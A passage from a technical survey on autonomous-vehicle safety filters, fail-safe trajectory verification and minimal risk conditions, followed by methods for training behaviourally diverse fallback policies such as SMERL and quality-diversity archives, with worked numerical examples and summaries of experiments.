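A safety filter uses this margin to supervise the primary policy $\pi$. In the simplest version, which Zheng and colleagues call a switching filter, the backup policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ takes over when the margin becomes too small:

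$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi(s_t) & \text{if } h(s_t)\ge\delta,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The buffer $\delta$ has to cover the most stopping margin the car can lose before the next check. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, so a car that checks twice a second needs a buffer of at least 10 metres, and more if the primary policy might accelerate.

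A second kind of filter corrects the primary policy gradually. It picks the action closest to the one the primary policy wanted, subject to

$$h\big(f(s,a)\big)\ge(1-\beta)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\beta\le 1,$$

which limits how fast the margin may shrink. A function $h$ used in this way is called a control barrier function. Suppose the car is 80 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so its margin is 30 metres, and the primary policy wants to hold that speed. With a buffer of 10 metres, the switching filter does nothing yet. With $\beta=0.1$, the barrier filter requires a margin of at least 27 metres half a second later, and it brakes at about 2.8 m/s². With $\beta=0.5$ it requires only 15 metres and lets the car continue.

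Real vehicles also steer and skid, which makes it hard to construct a valid barrier function for them. If the function is invalid, the filter may find no permissible action when another car cuts in. Zheng and colleagues describe backup control barrier functions as a remedy. Engineers choose a backup policy in advance, such as full braking, and define the set as the states from which that policy succeeds. The filter then always has a permissible action, as long as its assumptions hold. However, the set leaves out states from which the car could escape by other means, such as swerving.

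### The fail-safe induction

A planner can also check a specific fallback each time it plans, without computing the whole set. The vehicle acts on a new plan only if the plan leaves it with a safe fallback at the next step. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it already has.

The proof that the car always has a valid fallback is by induction. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, and its first fallback is to stay there. Suppose the car has a valid fallback in some planning cycle. If the planner proposes a new plan and the checker finds a safe fallback at the end of the plan's first stretch, the car adopts both. If the check fails or the planner crashes, the car follows the old fallback, which is still valid. Either way, it has a valid fallback in the next cycle. The proof does not depend on the quality of the proposed plans, so the planner can be a neural network or even a random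 number generator.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, plans every half second and can brake at 4 m/s². A lorry is standing 70 metres ahead. To continue for one more cycle and then stop, the car needs 10 metres for the cycle and 50 metres for braking, or 60 metres in total.

| Clear road ahead | Needed to continue for one cycle, then stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 60 m | Continue |
| 60 m | 60 m | Continue |
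| 50 m | 60 m | Brake now and stop after 50 m |

The car stops just short of the lorry. If the lorry drives off while the car is braking, a new plan passes the check and the car speeds up again. The calculation has to include every delay, because if the brakes respond half a second later than the planner assumed, the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s.

Engineers also have to decide how gently the car should brake in the fallback. At 2 m/s² it would need 100 metres to stop, and the extra time would let other road users reach more places, so the checker would reject more plans. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, chose 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution.

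### Fail-safe trajectories on a test car

*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) applied the induction to a full-size car. The system calculates every place that other road users could legally reach, not just their most likely path. It then finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car could still reach a safe state, and plans a fallback trajectory from there. The car may follow its intended trajectory until that moment, so the system intervenes as late as it safely can.

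The fallback lasts five seconds in their tests, but the guarantee has to last longer. It therefore has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle travels at $v_{\text{lead}}$ and can brake at $b_{\text{lead}}$, at least as hard as the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's brakes take $t_r$ seconds to respond, the distance is

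$$\Delta=\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}+v\,t_r.$$

If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 4 m/s², and the delay is 0.3 seconds, then $\Delta$ is 50 − 25 + 6 = 31 metres.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, using foam obstacles and simulated traffic. In one, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam vehicle until the fallback took over and stopped it directly in front of the obstacle. In others, the car swerved around a pedestrian and around a vehicle that had cut in. The car remained safe in every experiment, and verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three that the paper describes in detail. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles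 from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in recorded urban traffic, where the vehicle executed only safe trajectories even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

Pek and Althoff tested how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic. They recorded a human driver on four drives of a 17 km route near Munich and later checked the driver's inputs as if a planner had proposed them. The drive with the most interventions lasted about 23 minutes, and 101 of its 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. By their analysis, 47 of these failures were justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules and 14 because the solver failed to find a fallback that existed.

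The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This disruption is modest, which is good evidence that the method doesn't keep a car from making progress in city traffic. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the system never controlled the car on those drives. Later researchers have used the method as a backup for newer kinds of planner. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

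### Road users the car cannot see

The induction also has to cover road users that the sensors have not yet detected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, July 2026) cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other road user from a Waymo vehicle. The paper's planner builds a tree of possible trajectories and keeps a trajectory only if it is free of collisions when visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The trajectory must also leave a fallback that works wherever hidden or visible road users could go.

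The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where the visible distance shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car's target speed is 15 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². It starts braking after one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. Over the crest, where it can see only 15 metres, it cannot safely travel faster than about 11 m/s. They compared three planners, first on a clear road and then with a stationary vehicle just behind the crest.

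| Planner | Clear road | Hidden stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only visible traffic | Holds its speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again | Stops just in time |
| Allows for the filter when planning | Slows down early | Stops in time |

A filter was enough to prevent the collision, but the car drove smoothly only when the primary planner took the filter's limits into account. The experiment shows this clearly, but only for one road with traffic in one lane, and it includes no failure rates. The guarantee assumes that the car perfectly perceives everything in its line of sight and calculates everywhere that others can go.

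### Many vehicles without communication

In the methods above, one vehicle protects itself against the others. Vehicles that all follow the same scheme can share a junction without exchanging plans. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, August 2026) describes such a method. Each vehicle plans a nominal trajectory and a contingency trajectory that ends in a stop. Both begin with the same action, as in Alsterda and colleagues' controller.

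Each vehicle also has a disc around it, large enough to contain one more step at full acceleration followed by a complete stop. For a vehicle of radius $r$, with time step $T$ and speed $v^+$ after that step, the radius of the disc is

$$R=r+\frac{v+v^+}{2}\,T+\frac{(v^+)^2}{2b}.$$

The other vehicles can compute this disc from the vehicle's present state, so they don't need to know where it is going. While two discs are apart, their vehicles keep updating a dividing line between the discs. If the discs begin to overlap, each vehicle has to keep its contingency trajectory on its own side of the last line.

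In the simulation, 50 vehicles crossed a four-way junction, turning or going straight without announcing which. Each had a radius of 0.4 metres, a top speed of 3 m/s and brakes that delivered 2 m/s², so the largest disc had a radius of 3.25 metres. All 50 reached their exits. The smallest distance between two vehicles' centres was 1.026 metres, and they would have touched at 0.8 metres. The proof assumes that each vehicle's motion is known exactly, that nothing disturbs it, and that each vehicle detects every neighbour whose disc overlaps its own. At a road speed of 20 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s², the disc would have a radius of more than 54 metres, and the sensors would have to reach twice as far.

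### The minimal risk condition

Sometimes a vehicle cannot resume its trip, for example after a serious sensor or steering failure, and has to end it safely. Engineers call the target state a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4 and above, the vehicle has to reach this condition without relying on a human.

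Zheng and colleagues define the corresponding fallback mathematically. If $\mathcal{M}\subseteq\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of minimal risk conditions, the policy must guarantee that for some finite $K$

$$s_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for } 0\le t\le K,\qquad s_t\in\mathcal{M}\ \text{ for all } t\ge K.$$

A control-invariant set only requires the vehicle to stay safe, which it could do by driving forever. This definition also requires it to arrive somewhere and stay there. The right place depends on the fault. A car with working sensors may be able to pull onto the shoulder. For a car that has lost all external positioning, Zheng and colleagues also describe a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed sensors and a steering sensor.

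A United Nations body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

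A draft amendment from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording emphasises the state the vehicle reaches and, unlike "minimal", "mitigated" doesn't imply that no safer state was available. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, amendments to the parallel global technical regulation refer to deceleration limits for the fallback and to a description of how the system responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or removal of automated functions.

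Zheng and colleagues point out that researchers rarely connect their formal fallbacks to these regulatory definitions. This matters because a proof that the car will stop does not establish that it will stop in an acceptable place. The proof would still hold if the car stopped on a railway crossing, and stopping has caused harm in real cases.

### When the model is wrong

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, guarantee safety only "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors". Suppose the planner in the lorry example models braking at 4 m/s², but the road is as slippery as the ice in Alsterda and colleagues' experiment and allows only about 1 m/s². The car then needs 200 metres to stop but starts braking 50 metres from the lorry, so it hits the lorry at about 17 m/s even though every check passed. The ice raises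 $q$, the chance that the fallback fails, as well as $p$.

Perception is a harder problem. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, and the two 2026 methods rely on similar assumptions. But in the left turn across traffic, the trouble began with a position estimate that was off by several metres. An obstacle 10 metres closer than measured is as dangerous as a half-second delay. Filters that respond to sensor faults usually rely on the system recognising a fault immediately, but calibration often drifts gradually.

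Other people may also break the rules. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision happens anyway, they can prove that someone else violated traffic law. Such a proof may settle liability, but it doesn't prevent injuries. Their planner also ignores following vehicles when the car stays in its lane, because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance. A vehicle following too closely could therefore hit the car during a verified emergency stop.

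Engineers can answer part of this objection by widening the margins. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging obstacles to allow for errors in the car's motion, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edge of the visible area as hidden. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2026 filter that widens its margin as the system's estimate of its uncertainty rises, though this fails if the estimate is too low.

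A checked route to a safe state relies on a few explicit assumptions. Engineers can measure braking distance and delay on a test track and keep monitoring them on the road, which they cannot do for every judgement inside a learned policy. This argument is convincing for brakes but less so for perception, because nobody has a reliable upper limit on how wrong an object detector can be.

### Frozen robots and larger safe sets

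If engineers assume less about other road users, the vehicle may be unable to move. In the earlier cut-in example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the car in the next lane at 20 m/s. Suppose the planner must allow for that car to swerve in at any moment and brake at 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle's only escape is to brake equally hard. Even with no reaction delay, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 900/8 − 400/8 = 62.5 metres. As it draws level, the gap shrinks to zero and it is safe only if it is no faster than the other car, so it can never overtake.

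Crowds can also cause the freezing robot problem. A pedestrian who may walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 10 metres of where they started after five seconds. With enough pedestrians, these areas cover all the free ground, and the only plan that passes the check is to stand still.

The fail-safe induction reduces the problem considerably because the car has to verify only the next short stretch and a fallback, rather than its whole intended route. The circles of positions other road users could reach therefore have less time to grow. Traffic rules reduce the problem further by ruling out some movements. But each rule engineers add also narrows the guarantee, which no longer covers people who break that rule.

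Engineers can also enlarge the safe set without assuming anything more about other people. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, computes the largest control-invariant set. It normally works on a grid of states, which becomes impractical at about five state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables require ten billion points. According to Zheng and colleagues, researchers now train neural networks to approximate these sets, but formally certifying the results for critical driving situations remains an open problem.

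Pek and Althoff use a more modest method that already runs in real time. They combine the states from which the car can brake with those from which it can swerve into the next lane. At 20 m/s with a 0.3-second delay, the car needs 56 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only about 25 metres to move across a 3.5-metre lane at their lateral acceleration limit of 8 m/s². If the next lane is free, the car can therefore get much closer to the obstacle before the fallback has to take over.

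### Primary policies that never learn

Oh and colleagues (2025) studied a safety filter for high-speed racing and raised a different concern, which Zheng and colleagues call skill degradation. If a filter corrects every dangerous action, the primary policy never experiences the consequences and may not learn to avoid such actions. It could learn to drive up to the limit and rely on the filter to brake. The car would then depend on the filter all the time, and if the filter's model were wrong, the primary policy would not have learned to drive safely without it.

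The problem arises mainly when the filter is active during training. Designers could train the policy in simulation without the filter and add the filter only on the road, or penalize each intervention in the reward, which resembles what Nyberg and colleagues did at the crest. They also suggest training a model to predict how the filter would act at later steps, while still applying the exact filter to the next action. An error in the learned model could then make the driving less efficient but would not weaken the guarantee.

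## Training a second policy that solves the task another way

Even a safe stop does not get the car across the junction. Another option is to train a second policy, like the slow crossing in the left turn, that completes the task but passes through different states.

A second policy can help even when engineers did not predict the failure. Suppose something changes how the world behaves, or what the sensors report, but only in some region $B$ of the state space. A policy that never enters $B$ performs exactly as it did in training, because nothing has changed in the states it visits. If it enters $B$ in a share $\rho$ of its runs, its chance of failure rises by at most $\rho$. For example, a fallback that normally fails in 1% of runs and enters $B$ in 2% will fail in at most 3%, even if the primary policy always enters $B$ and now fails every time. Engineers can prepare this fallback without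 knowing where $B$ is or what will change there, by making the two policies visit as few of the same states as possible.

The second policy needs an incentive to behave differently from the first. Ordinary training keeps improving one policy and discards the worse solutions it finds on the way, and repeating it may produce the same behaviour again. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 policies trained independently on each of four simulated walking robots converged to the same behaviour.

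### What counts as a different solution

Lecerf and colleagues provide this incentive through the reward. They define a valid strategy as the behaviour of any policy that solves the task well enough. Depending on the task, this means that the policy reaches a goal state, such as the far side of the junction, or that its expected reward exceeds some threshold $G_{\min}$.

A near-optimal policy, which they call "sub-optimal", is one whose value from the starting state $s_0$ is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

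$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)<\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-G_{\min}$, this is the same as the threshold test. The margin is a limit on the performance cost of the fallback.

Two policies are sufficiently different if the behavioural distance $M$ between their trajectories is at least some value $d$. For the left turn, Lecerf and colleagues compare how much time each policy spends at each speed. If $\mu_1(v)$ and $\mu_*(v)$ are the densities of speed $v$ under the fallback and the primary policy, then

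$$M=\int\big|\mu_1(v)-\mu_*(v)\big|\,dv.$$

This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if the policies never drive at the same speed. For example, suppose the fast crossing spends 30% of its time between 18 and 22 m/s and 70% above that range, while the slow crossing spends 60% below the range and 40% within it. The differences in the three speed bands are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, so $M=1.4$.

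### A penalty for imitation

At the end of each training run, the fallback receives an extra reward, which is always negative:

$$R_{\text{pen}}=-\frac{\alpha}{M+\delta}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ (unrelated to the share used in CVaR) scales the penalty, and $\delta$ keeps it finite when $M=0$. Lecerf and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.1$. Each time step in their simulation lowers the reward by 0.1, so the penalty is easy to express as a delay.

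| Behavioural distance $M$ | Penalty | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100 steps |
| 0.8 | −1.11 | 11 steps |
| 1.4 | −0.67 | 7 steps |
| 2 | −0.48 | 5 steps |

A fallback that exactly copies the primary policy loses twice as much as one that crashes. Once the fallback is clearly different, however, it gains little from differing more. Increasing the difference from 1.4 to 2 is worth only about two time steps, so the ordinary reward again determines how the fallback drives.

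The two policies train at the same time, for 300,000 steps each. After every run, the program compares the fallback's speeds with the average of the last 100 samples in the primary policy's memory. The primary policy receives no penalty, so it is free to find the fastest crossing. Both policies explored similarly for the first 50,000 steps and then diverged. The primary policy settled after about 200,000 steps, and the fallback's penalty could not stabilize before then. The slow crossing was easier to discover, so an agent trained only for speed could well find it early and then abandon it.

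To train more fallbacks, engineers penalise each new policy for resembling any earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of policies. Lecerf and colleagues recommend choosing the number of policies according to how many changes engineers expect in the environment. Engineers therefore still need some foresight, but they only have to estimate the number of changes, not describe each one.

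### Setting the size of the penalty

The method fails if $\alpha$ is badly chosen. Lecerf and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and found a critical value at which the fallback switched to a different crossing. In their results, any threshold $d$ between about 0.8 and 1.4 separates the two behaviours.

The change is abrupt because the fallback has almost no options between imitating the primary policy and taking the slow crossing. A car that neither passes ahead of the first vehicle nor waits for the gap will hit something. Suppose a fallback that imitates the primary policy has $M=0.8$ because of chance variation between runs, while the slow crossing has $M=1.4$ and takes three steps longer. Choosing the slow crossing reduces the penalty by $\alpha(1/0.9-1/1.5)$, or about $0.44\alpha$, but loses 0.3 because of the extra time. The fallback therefore switches to the slow crossing once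 $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.68.

A very large $\alpha$ causes the opposite problem. If a crash raised $M$ from 1.4 to 2, it would reduce the penalty by $0.19\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 26, that reduction is larger than the 5 points lost in a collision, so the fallback would learn to crash in order to be different. Engineers can detect this by checking the policy's ordinary reward separately from the penalty.

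### The enlarged collision radius

Lecerf and colleagues tested the fallback with the 50% larger collision radius described earlier, which made only the fast crossing unsafe. A new optimal policy for the changed junction would have chosen the slow crossing, so the fallback had learned the right response without encountering the change in training.

The experiment demonstrates the principle clearly but is a weak test of safety. The results are plots of expected reward along ten sampled trajectories and do not include collision rates. The researchers also put the disturbance where only the primary policy would meet it, whereas fog would probably blur the second car too. They knew in advance that the junction had two solutions, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty would produce a good alternative where nobody knew of one.

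### SMERL and the worst changed environment

In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with the changed environments and work back to the policies an agent should learn. They give the example of a person who remembers several paths through a forest, including slower ones, and can still get through when the shortest path is blocked. Their method is SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning).

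Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of environments the agent might face, and let $J_{\mathcal{E}'}(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mathcal{E}'$. The aim is to find the set of policies

$$\Pi^*=\arg\max_{\bar\Pi}\;\min_{\mathcal{E}'\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{\pi\in\bar\Pi}\;J_{\mathcal{E}'}(\pi).$$

This is easiest to read from the inside out. In each environment, the agent uses whichever policy in the set $\bar\Pi$ works best there. The minimum is the lowest of these best results across environments, and training searches for the set that makes it as high as possible. Suppose one path scores 10 when open, another scores 9, and either might be blocked. A set of two policies that follow slight variations on the better path has a worst result of 0, while a set with one policy for each path has a worst result of 9.

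The agent trains in only one environment, so it cannot calculate this objective directly. Kumar and colleagues therefore reward variety among policies that already perform well. A single neural network represents all the policies, and an extra input $z$ selects one of them for a whole run. A second network, the discriminator, tries to infer $z$ from the states the agent visits. If $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that it gives to the correct policy in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of selecting that policy, the diversity reward is

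$$\tilde r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z).$$

With five equally likely policies, $p(z)=0.2$. A policy's reward is about 1.61 in a state that only it visits, because the discriminator can identify it with certainty, and zero in a state that all five visit equally often, because the discriminator can do no better than chance.

On its own, this reward would favour five distinctive ways to fail. SMERL therefore pays it only for runs whose total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the training environment $\mathcal{E}$:

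$$r_{\text{SMERL}}=r+\lambda\,\tilde r\quad\text{if }J_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi)\ge J_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,\qquad r_{\text{SMERL}}=r\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

Kumar and colleagues estimated the optimum by first training an ordinary agent. In the robot experiments they set $\varepsilon$ to 10% of that agent's score and the weight $\lambda$ to 10.

The DOMiNO method is similar but trains one policy only on the task reward, much like a primary policy. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that the other policies must earn a set fraction of that policy's reward, and that once they do, training focuses on making them different. Experiments in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) confirm that a lower fraction allows more variety, so designers can choose how much performance to give up for a more distinct fallback.

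### Which changes the theorem covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training for diversity finds the set of policies that is best in the worst case. The result covers a changed environment $\mathcal{E}'$ if its best policy $\pi'$ meets two conditions:

1. In the training environment, $\pi'$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.
2. $\pi'$ produces the same trajectories in the changed environment as in the training environment.

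Suppose the fastest path through the forest takes 100 seconds, another takes 108, and the tolerance is 10 seconds. If a tree falls across the fastest path, the theorem covers the change, because the 108-second path was already within the tolerance and the tree doesn't affect it. If the only remaining path takes 130 seconds, the change fails the first condition, because that path is outside the tolerance. If rain turns every path to mud, the change fails the second condition even if the same path is still the fastest, because the walker moves along it more slowly.

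The proof shows that the best policy for any covered environment is nearly optimal in training, so the agent can learn it without seeing the change. Conversely, every deterministic policy that is nearly optimal in training is the best policy for some covered environment. An agent that has learned all the nearly optimal policies therefore has the best policy for every covered change.

The theorem requires at least as many policies as there are nearly optimal ones, and that number can be very large. If a route has 20 forks and the choice at each fork hardly matters, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, nearly optimal policies. The argument also assumes finite sets of states and actions, and one step assumes that each action has a predictable result. The theorem therefore explains why variety should help, but it gives no guarantee for a robot with five policies, the number Kumar and colleagues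 used in their main experiments.

### Five policies and five trials

Those experiments used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to reach a target, while Walker and Hopper had to move at a set speed. Kumar and colleagues introduced three kinds of disturbance: an obstacle, a brief force on one joint, and the temporary failure of some motors. In each changed environment, the robot ran each of its five policies once and kept the one that scored best.

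SMERL matched or outperformed ordinary training under all three kinds of disturbance on all three robots. Some of the benefit came from having five attempts, since five ordinary policies usually did better than one. SMERL's advantage over those five is the best evidence that the variety itself helped. A simpler method that gave the diversity reward even to poor policies did better than SMERL when Walker's motors failed, but was less consistent elsewhere. Every method failed on most tests under the largest disturbances.

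The researchers also compared SMERL with adversarial training, which trains a single policy against an opponent that learns to disturb the agent, and which used five times as much training experience. The resulting policy handled forces and motor failures better than a single ordinary policy did, but handled obstacles worse. SMERL was more consistent across the tests. The comparison is not quite even, because SMERL could try five policies in the changed environment before its final score counted.

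The table gives the scores of SMERL's five policies on HalfCheetah for some of the forces tested. Scores closer to zero are better, and a robot that stayed at the start would score −1,500 over a full run.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
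| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 is the best in training but ranks fourth of five at a force of 300. At 500, the best is policy 3, which was the worst in training. An engineer who kept only the top scorer from training would have discarded the best policy at both forces. At 900, all five policies score almost as badly as standing still, so switching between them no longer helps.

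These figures come from a single training run, so the exact rankings may not be reliable. Variety among the policies also made no difference when HalfCheetah faced obstacles, because policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height in the published table. Kumar and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing candidate values on one of these obstacles, so that obstacle was not a fully unforeseen test of the method, even though the agent never trained on it.

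### Behaviour repertoires for damaged robots

Roboticists were already using stored alternatives to cope with damage to their robots. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, described a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. According to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), the method builds an archive of behaviours in simulation, and a damaged robot then tries some of them to find a working gait within minutes.

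An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the archive. Designers first choose a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers such as the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The algorithm divides the possible values into cells and keeps the best gait it finds for each. With five levels for each of six legs, there are $5^6$, or 15,625, cells. A gait that barely uses the left front leg may be slow on an intact robot, but it stays in the archive if it is the best in its cell. It is then available if that leg breaks, even if nobody simulated the break.

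The robot doesn't have time to try thousands of gaits, so a statistical model predicts how well each one will work and updates its predictions after every trial. If a gait that relies on the left front leg fails, the model also lowers its predictions for similar gaits, and the robot tries a quite different one. Algorithms that look for solutions that are both good and varied now form a field called quality-diversity.

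A large archive of policies covers more kinds of problems than one or two fallbacks, but each policy gets less training. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues observe that archive methods return thousands of policies, many of which fail at the task. Those that fail make poor contingency policies, however different they are.

### Repertoires in 2025 and 2026

Early repertoires came from simulators, so their quality depended on how well the simulator matched the robot. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a repertoire directly on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot, using five hours of data. They then disabled individual joints and whole legs. The robot used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose among its gaits. It improved over successive trials and, in one case of leg damage, recovered within eight trials.

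Their method outperformed all the baselines in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five on the real robot. The real-robot results are encouraging but come from only two runs. In simulation, the method did best when upper-leg joints failed. When whole legs failed, a rival method with only eight policies, all of which had to be near-optimal, often did better. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that their method lost partly because a single network produces all the gaits, so some of them share movement patterns and depend on the same legs.

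In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) vary the learning process itself. Each candidate policy uses a different subset of a network's neurons and has its own critic, a network that estimates how good the policy's actions are. The researchers report strong archives of policies on four simulated robots and propose using the archive as a library of backups. Separate critics seem a sensible way to reduce the habits that policies share, though they were not designed to remove every shared weakness.

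Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues avoid a large archive by training a small group of policies that repel one another. If policy $i$ has score $f_i$ and behaviour descriptor $b_i$, the starting point for their method is to maximise

$$\sum_i f_i-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_if_j}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Two identical policies that each score $f$ are together worth $2f-f=f$, so the duplicate adds nothing. If they behave very differently, they are worth almost $2f$. When the researchers applied this formula exactly, it sometimes rewarded a policy for getting worse at the task in order to move away from the others. They therefore altered the method so that every policy always has an incentive to improve.

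The repulsion lowered the average score on the walking robots but largely preserved the performance of the best policies. In the Atari game Seaquest, all the independently trained policies patrolled near the sea floor, but in four of five training runs the best policy from the repelling group operated just below the surface and outscored them all. Looking for a fallback can therefore lead to a better primary policy. The main experiments measured quality and variety in unchanged environments, so they don't show how well these groups handle unforeseen failures.

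Some alternatives are hard to reach by small changes to an existing policy. To find them, *Trajectory First* (2025) uses an evolutionary search over whole sequences of actions and then trains a separate policy from each good sequence. This matters most when worse solutions lie between the useful alternatives, as with the two ways of crossing the junction.

### Surprises that are not local

The argument for a different route assumes that a surprise disrupts only part of the state space. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL fails when this assumption is false. They expect local changes, such as a few new obstacles, to be common in navigation. But a surprise need not be local. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines a "novelty" as a sudden change that the agent has not seen before and could not have anticipated. This definition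 does not limit the extent of the change.

A small calculation shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose the state space has ten regions, and the primary policy passes through three of them and the fallback through three others. A surprise spoils some of the ten regions at random, and a policy fails if the surprise spoils any region on its path.

| Regions spoiled | Chance that the primary policy fails | Chance that the fallback also fails if the primary does |
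|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 53% | 38% |
| 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 91% |

The fallback is perfect when one region is spoiled but nearly worthless when five are, even though the two policies share no regions. Real policies can never be this separate, because every policy must use some regions of the junction, such as the approach road and the exit.

Defenders can reply that a widespread change does not harm every policy equally. Worn brakes affect every manoeuvre, but a policy that brakes gently may still work when one that brakes late does not. The HalfCheetah results support this, since a force of 500 disturbed all five policies but their scores ranged from −284 to −1,196. This seems the better argument for behavioural variety, but it holds only if at least one policy tolerates the change, and training for difference doesn't ensure that.

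### Who decides what counts as different

A designer has to choose the features that the behavioural distance compares. In the left turn, speed was a good choice because the researchers knew that the two solutions differed in speed. However, a distribution of speeds doesn't record their order. The distance between a car that accelerates from 15 to 25 m/s and one that slows from 25 to 15 m/s at the same rate would be 0, even though they reach the oncoming traffic at different times. Conversely, two policies may drive at very different speeds and still rely on the same faulty position estimate.

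Longer lists of features don't remove the problem. *MAPLE* (2026), a method for training driving policies, encourages varied driving styles using features that include acceleration, time to collision, position in the lane and the timing of lane changes. These are reasonable features for traffic, but a designer still had to choose them. Grillotti and colleagues use a network to derive the descriptor from the robot's state, but they find that performance depends critically on which measurements the network receives. They expect that without the rear-leg joints, the robot would learn less varied ways of using its rear legs and cope worse when those legs failed.

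A second policy can differ from the first without solving the task another way. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues trained five versions of a language model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded differences in features such as their use of Python code and mathematical symbols. The versions developed distinct writing styles and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, but the researchers report that most of the differences were in presentation rather than strategy. Switching to another version would therefore not help with a problem that defeats the shared strategy.

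*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) was an earlier attempt to remove the designer's choice. It compares policies by how often they visit each combination of state and action. If the agent can observe the full state, these frequencies determine the policy, so the comparison omits no aspect of behaviour. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that they can accurately estimate the distance between policies from enough sampled runs.

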